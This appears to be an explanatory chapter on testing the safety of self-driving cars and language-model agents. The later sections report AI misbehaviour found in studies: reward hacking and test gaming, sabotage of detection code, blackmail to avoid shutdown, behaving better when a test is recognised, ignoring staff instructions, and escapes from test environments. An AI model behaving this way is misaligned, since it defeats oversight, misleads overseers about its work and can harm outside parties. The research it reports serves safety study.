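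Similar incidents had occurred on 18 May, and Paoletto reports that the November ones happened despite corrective actions. The ban was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo responded by pausing freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it, which *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

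Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries, so they would not add to a count of injury crashes, however dangerous they were for the workers. Even injuries there might barely change the average injury rate. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes a freeway closure, and a car is 100 times as likely to injure someone on that mile as on any other. Its overall injury rate would be about 1% higher than if closures were as safe as other roads.

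The EU's list of physical tests includes roadworks and an officer signalling the car to stop. Such a test could reveal a car that always fails, but would probably miss one that fails occasionally. A car that wrongly enters one closure in 50 will pass a single test 98% of the time.

The public statements don't explain why the cars entered the closure. The simulator may have lacked closures like this one, or made them too easy to recognise. The objective may also have given too little weight to staying out. Each problem would need a different fix, and outsiders can't tell which occurred without knowing the objective and the simulated test results.

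California's order bans Waymo from freeways until the company demonstrates effective corrective action, but still allows it to drive on ordinary streets. A convincing demonstration would include tests on closures that the engineers did not use to develop the fix, since the May corrections did not prevent the November incidents.

### Releasing too early or too late

Delay can also hurt people. Suppose human drivers in one city cause 10 injury crashes a month. Automated cars replacing them would cause 2 a month if they work as the tests suggest, or 30 if they have a hidden fault. Another six months of testing would show whether they have the fault.

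If the cars are good, waiting results in 8 × 6 = 48 extra injury crashes. If they are faulty, releasing them now causes 20 extra crashes a month until someone identifies the fault and withdraws them. If that takes two months, the total is 40, and immediate release leads to fewer expected crashes as long as the chance of a fault is below about 55%. If it takes a year, the total is 240 and the break-even chance falls to one in six.

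In most of the futures that Kalra and Groves (2017) modelled in *The Enemy of Good*, releasing automated cars when they were slightly safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. This is a strong argument against demanding perfection, but it assumes that the cars are safer at release, and simulator bias can make that uncertain.

A limited release reduces the harm from a mistake but also gives up some of the benefit. If the automated cars do only a twentieth of the city's driving for those six months, a hidden fault causes at most six extra crashes. But if the cars are good, the city has about 46 crashes that a full release would have prevented.

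The right balance can differ between settings for the same car. Waymo's cars have a very good overall record, and keeping them off all roads because of the freeway incidents would give up that benefit. But letting them continue past freeway construction crews would expose those workers to a fault that had already recurred after attempts to fix it. The freeway ban avoids both problems, though it could lead to more injuries on the rest of the freeway if the cars are safer there than human drivers. Injury rates for freeway driving alone, together with the number of closures the cars passed correctly, would show whether a narrower restriction could protect the workers while giving up less safety elsewhere on the freeway.

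## Language-model agents and simulated tasks

A *language-model agent* is a language model that acts through software. It can read files, run commands and send messages, and each result affects its next step. Developers train it much as they train a simulated car. They give it practice tasks with invented users and files, and an automatic grader scores its work.

Suppose the delivery robot's makers want an agent that fixes bugs in their booking software. A practice task might contain a copy of the software with a bug that assigns two parcels to one robot, an email from a made-up customer, and 20 automatic tests. The state is the conversation and the files, an action is a message or a command, and the reward is 1 if all 20 tests pass. The agent can earn the reward by fixing the bug, or by writing code that recognises the 20 test cases and returns the expected answers, which is reward hacking.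 It can also earn the reward if it fixes the bug but deletes a year of customer records, because no test checks the records.

A programmer can add a penalty for deleted records, since a program can detect the deletion. Much of the harm a language model can do is harder to score. If it gives bad advice about a medicine, any injury happens later, to someone outside the simulation. Developers therefore often train a second network to judge how harmful an answer is.

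### A reward for help and a cost for harm

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Its output then serves as the reward. A single comparison combines judgments about helpfulness and harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone asking how to become a serial killer. The more complete answer is more helpful but also more harmful than a refusal, so a rater who must pick one has to decide how to trade these off.

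Dai and colleagues asked for the two rankings separately and trained two networks. The reward model R learned from the helpfulness rankings, using the standard formula

P(answer A preferred to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If A scores 2 points more than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. The cost model C learned from the harm rankings in the same way, and also from labels marking each answer as safe or harmful. Raters could label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Training pushed the cost above zero for harmful answers and below zero for safe ones.

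The researchers first wrote the constraint as C ≤ 0 for every answer to every prompt. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. The Lagrangian method, described earlier for robots, adjusts the weight on the cost during training. After three rounds of training on a small model, Alpaca-7B, human evaluators found it both more helpful and less harmful.

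As with the robot's close passes, a limit on the average still allows some harm. Here, safe answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of +5, the average is −0.4, which meets a limit of d = 0. A model that refuses every request, like a car that stays parked, avoids harm without doing its job, so the training objective must still reward helpfulness.

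Two methods change how training enforces the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of meeting its limit, and adds a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable weight. Both methods still depend on a learned cost model. If the raters overlooked a kind of harm, the cost model may score it as safe, and a policy can then meet the limit while causing that harm.

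### Passing the tests without doing the work

Agents also find ways to pass graders for programming tasks without solving the tasks, even though these graders look more objective than human raters. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes agents that obtained a published fix instead of repairing the software themselves. Setting up a practice task could also leave traces of the correct solution among the files. When the developers screened and audited their tasks, they found many exploits they hadn't seen during training.

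*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) measured how often five models cheated at text-based games. Most cheated more often on harder tasks. Instructions to obey the rules reduced cheating but didn't end it. Models that kept their memory between games tended to continue cheating once they had started.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four models on 1,461 programming problems with a grader that had known flaws. A second, stricter grader checked the same programs but had no effect on the reward. When the instructions described the flaws, the pass rate on the flawed grader rose during training while the pass rate on the strict one stayed near zero. From the training score alone, the models would have appeared to be getting better at programming. Forbidding the models to use the flaws delayed and reduced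 the cheating but did not prevent it.

Penalising a model whenever a detector finds cheating could teach it to hide the cheating from the detector instead of giving it up. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a method that repairs the practice environment when an agent exploits a flaw in it, and leaves the agent's score alone. After the repair, the exploit no longer raises the score. Over 160 training steps, this produced better results on unseen problems than penalising the suspicious runs or discarding them. The Tartu researchers took a similar approach when they corrected their simulated tyres.

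### What else a model learns from cheating

A language model may generalise more broadly from bad behaviour in training than a car that learns to drive around a stop line, which has probably learned only about stop lines. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises a 2025 finding that training models to write insecure code without being asked for it also made them give malicious advice and act deceptively in unrelated conversations. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, nor did training on insecure code that the user wanted for teaching.

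In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reward hacking could do the same. They told a model that had not yet had safety training about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its instructions or through invented documents added to its training data. They then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew it could cheat on.

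The model learned to cheat, as expected, and at about the same time began to cooperate with malicious users and fake agreement with its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks.

Stopping the cheating itself helped, and so did making the safety training more varied. The third helpful change was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable. The model still cheated in almost every run, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, probably because a model told it may cheat doesn't learn to be a system that breaks rules. This explanation fits the finding that training on insecure code was harmless when the code was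 for teaching.

The experiment shows that the effect can happen but not how often it does, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose the exploitable tasks. The remedy also has limits. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated nearly 100% of the time when the training instructions described a loophole, and almost never once the researchers removed that description. This result is encouraging only if nothing in real use resembles the training instructions. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that about 56,000 invented documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour did not give the same protection.

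Cheating can also spread to models that never trained on the flawed grader. Hu and colleagues gave other models ten passing programs, written by a model that had learned to cheat, as examples. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated in 85% of its own programs, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. A company's agents could therefore pick up cheating caused by another developer's reward error through shared code.

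### When the model recognises the test

A language model's training data includes many descriptions of safety tests, so the model may recognise when it is being tested. The policy driving a simulated car may respond to odd-looking images, but it has no concept of a safety test. If a language model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its results predict little about real use, even with a perfect grader. This differs from ordinary goal misgeneralisation, which doesn't require the policy to respond to the testing itself.

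Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* gave models access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model Claude attempted blackmail after reading emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. The researchers then prompted Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it described the situation as real, and in 6.5% of those in which it described it as a test. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of the study.

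This gap doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour, because the model sorted the runs itself and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic also knew of no such case in real use. Contrived tests can produce false alarms as well as false confidence. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites work on Google's Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell to nearly zero when the settings were more realistic and had fewer nudges to misbehave.

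In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute distinguishes two reasons a model may suspect it is being tested. One is the task, such as a request that reads like an exam question, and the other is the environment, such as an unconvincing file system. If real users make the same kind of request, the task will also raise suspicion in real use, so the test is still representative. Suspicion caused by the environment distorts the result. To tell the two apart, the institute took coding tasks from its own staff's work with Claude and reran them in the test environment.

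### Forecasts that a developer can check

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, is the strongest attempt to make tests resemble real use. The researchers take real, de-identified conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, have the new model write the next answer, and count how often it misbehaves. After release, they apply the same measurement to real conversations and compare the two rates. This directly tests predictive validity, which few driving studies try to do for safety outcomes.

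A model asked to classify transcripts labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. On this and two other measures of test recognition, the results for the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

The forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about a tool. Where the real rate changed by at least half between releases, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the subset where it could be compared with the conventional method of testing on prompts that had caused trouble before, it was right 92% of the time, and the conventional method was right 54% of the time.

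Predicting the rates was harder. Across three releases, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but for GPT-5.4 the method did no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. It did better mainly on the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

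To find the cause of the errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. The simulated rates should then have matched the real ones, so any difference had to come from the simulation. These differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The environment is hardest to copy when the model being tested is an agent. An unreleased model can't be tested on live systems, because it might cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the results of the agent's commands, using the original records, a copy of the code and read-only access to some services. A judge model, given a real run and a simulated one, mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, almost the 50%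 expected from guessing.

Rare harm is as hard to find in simulated conversations as on the road. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling for such failures. Outsiders also lack access to the private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

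Developers can also directly track whether a model recognises tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often its model says it is being tested during safety tests with how often it says so during ordinary use. The rates were similar except in tests that tried to trick the model, where noticing the trick may be good behaviour. This check misses a model that recognises a test without saying so.

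### How OpenAI decides on release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's development into three stages. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The table draws on a fuller account from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

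| Stage | Where the model works | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by employees | The internet, internal messages and source code | The model's training, automatic filters, monitoring |
| Public release | Outside users' own tasks | The model's training, automatic filters, later investigation |

Before employees can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests it for specific failures and replays records of past programming work to see how it behaves. Before public release, it runs more tests, reviews alerts from employees' use and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. EconoTimes reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra and other models when it needed more time to meet its standards.

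The middle stage has already revealed failures that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. Staff told it to post some results only on an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions told entrants to publish theirs, and the model published them. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from this and other incidents, and added a monitor that reviews a whole run, because a series of acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor.

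People inside the company make most of these decisions. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. The campaign site Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes court testimony in which the committee's chair said the committee had twice formally requested a delay. By contrast, automated cars in the EU need an outside authority's approval. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

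### Where the comparison with cars weakens

The lessons about objectives apply well to language-model agents. An agent that copies a published fix and a car that drives around the stop line both exploit a gap between the score and the task. Omitting a penalty for damage to customer records causes the same kind of problem as omitting one for harm to pedestrians.

Harm is harder to define for a language-model agent than for a simulated car. A simulator can detect that a car has touched a person, but whether a paragraph about poisons causes harm depends on the reader, who could use it to treat a patient or to kill someone. A counterfactual measure of harm needs a baseline here too, and it isn't obvious whether that should be a refusal, a web search or an older model's answer.

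Testing is also less safely contained for language-model agents than for simulated cars, which can't leave their simulator. In July 2026, during an internal security test, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 November, EconoTimes reported that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 escapes from test environments. Under Premise 3, designers should look for errors where those errors hurt nobody, and for an agent they have to build and guard that place.

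Simulations for language-model agents are easier to calibrate in one respect, since a copy of a program in a test environment can behave exactly like the original, whereas simulated tyres only approximate real ones. But engineers can measure a tyre's grip and put the figure into a simulator, while developers have no comparable constant for what users will ask next month. Williams and colleagues found that a typical misbehaviour rate varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, although changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. A simulation calibrated on users' conversations may therefore need recalibrating within months.
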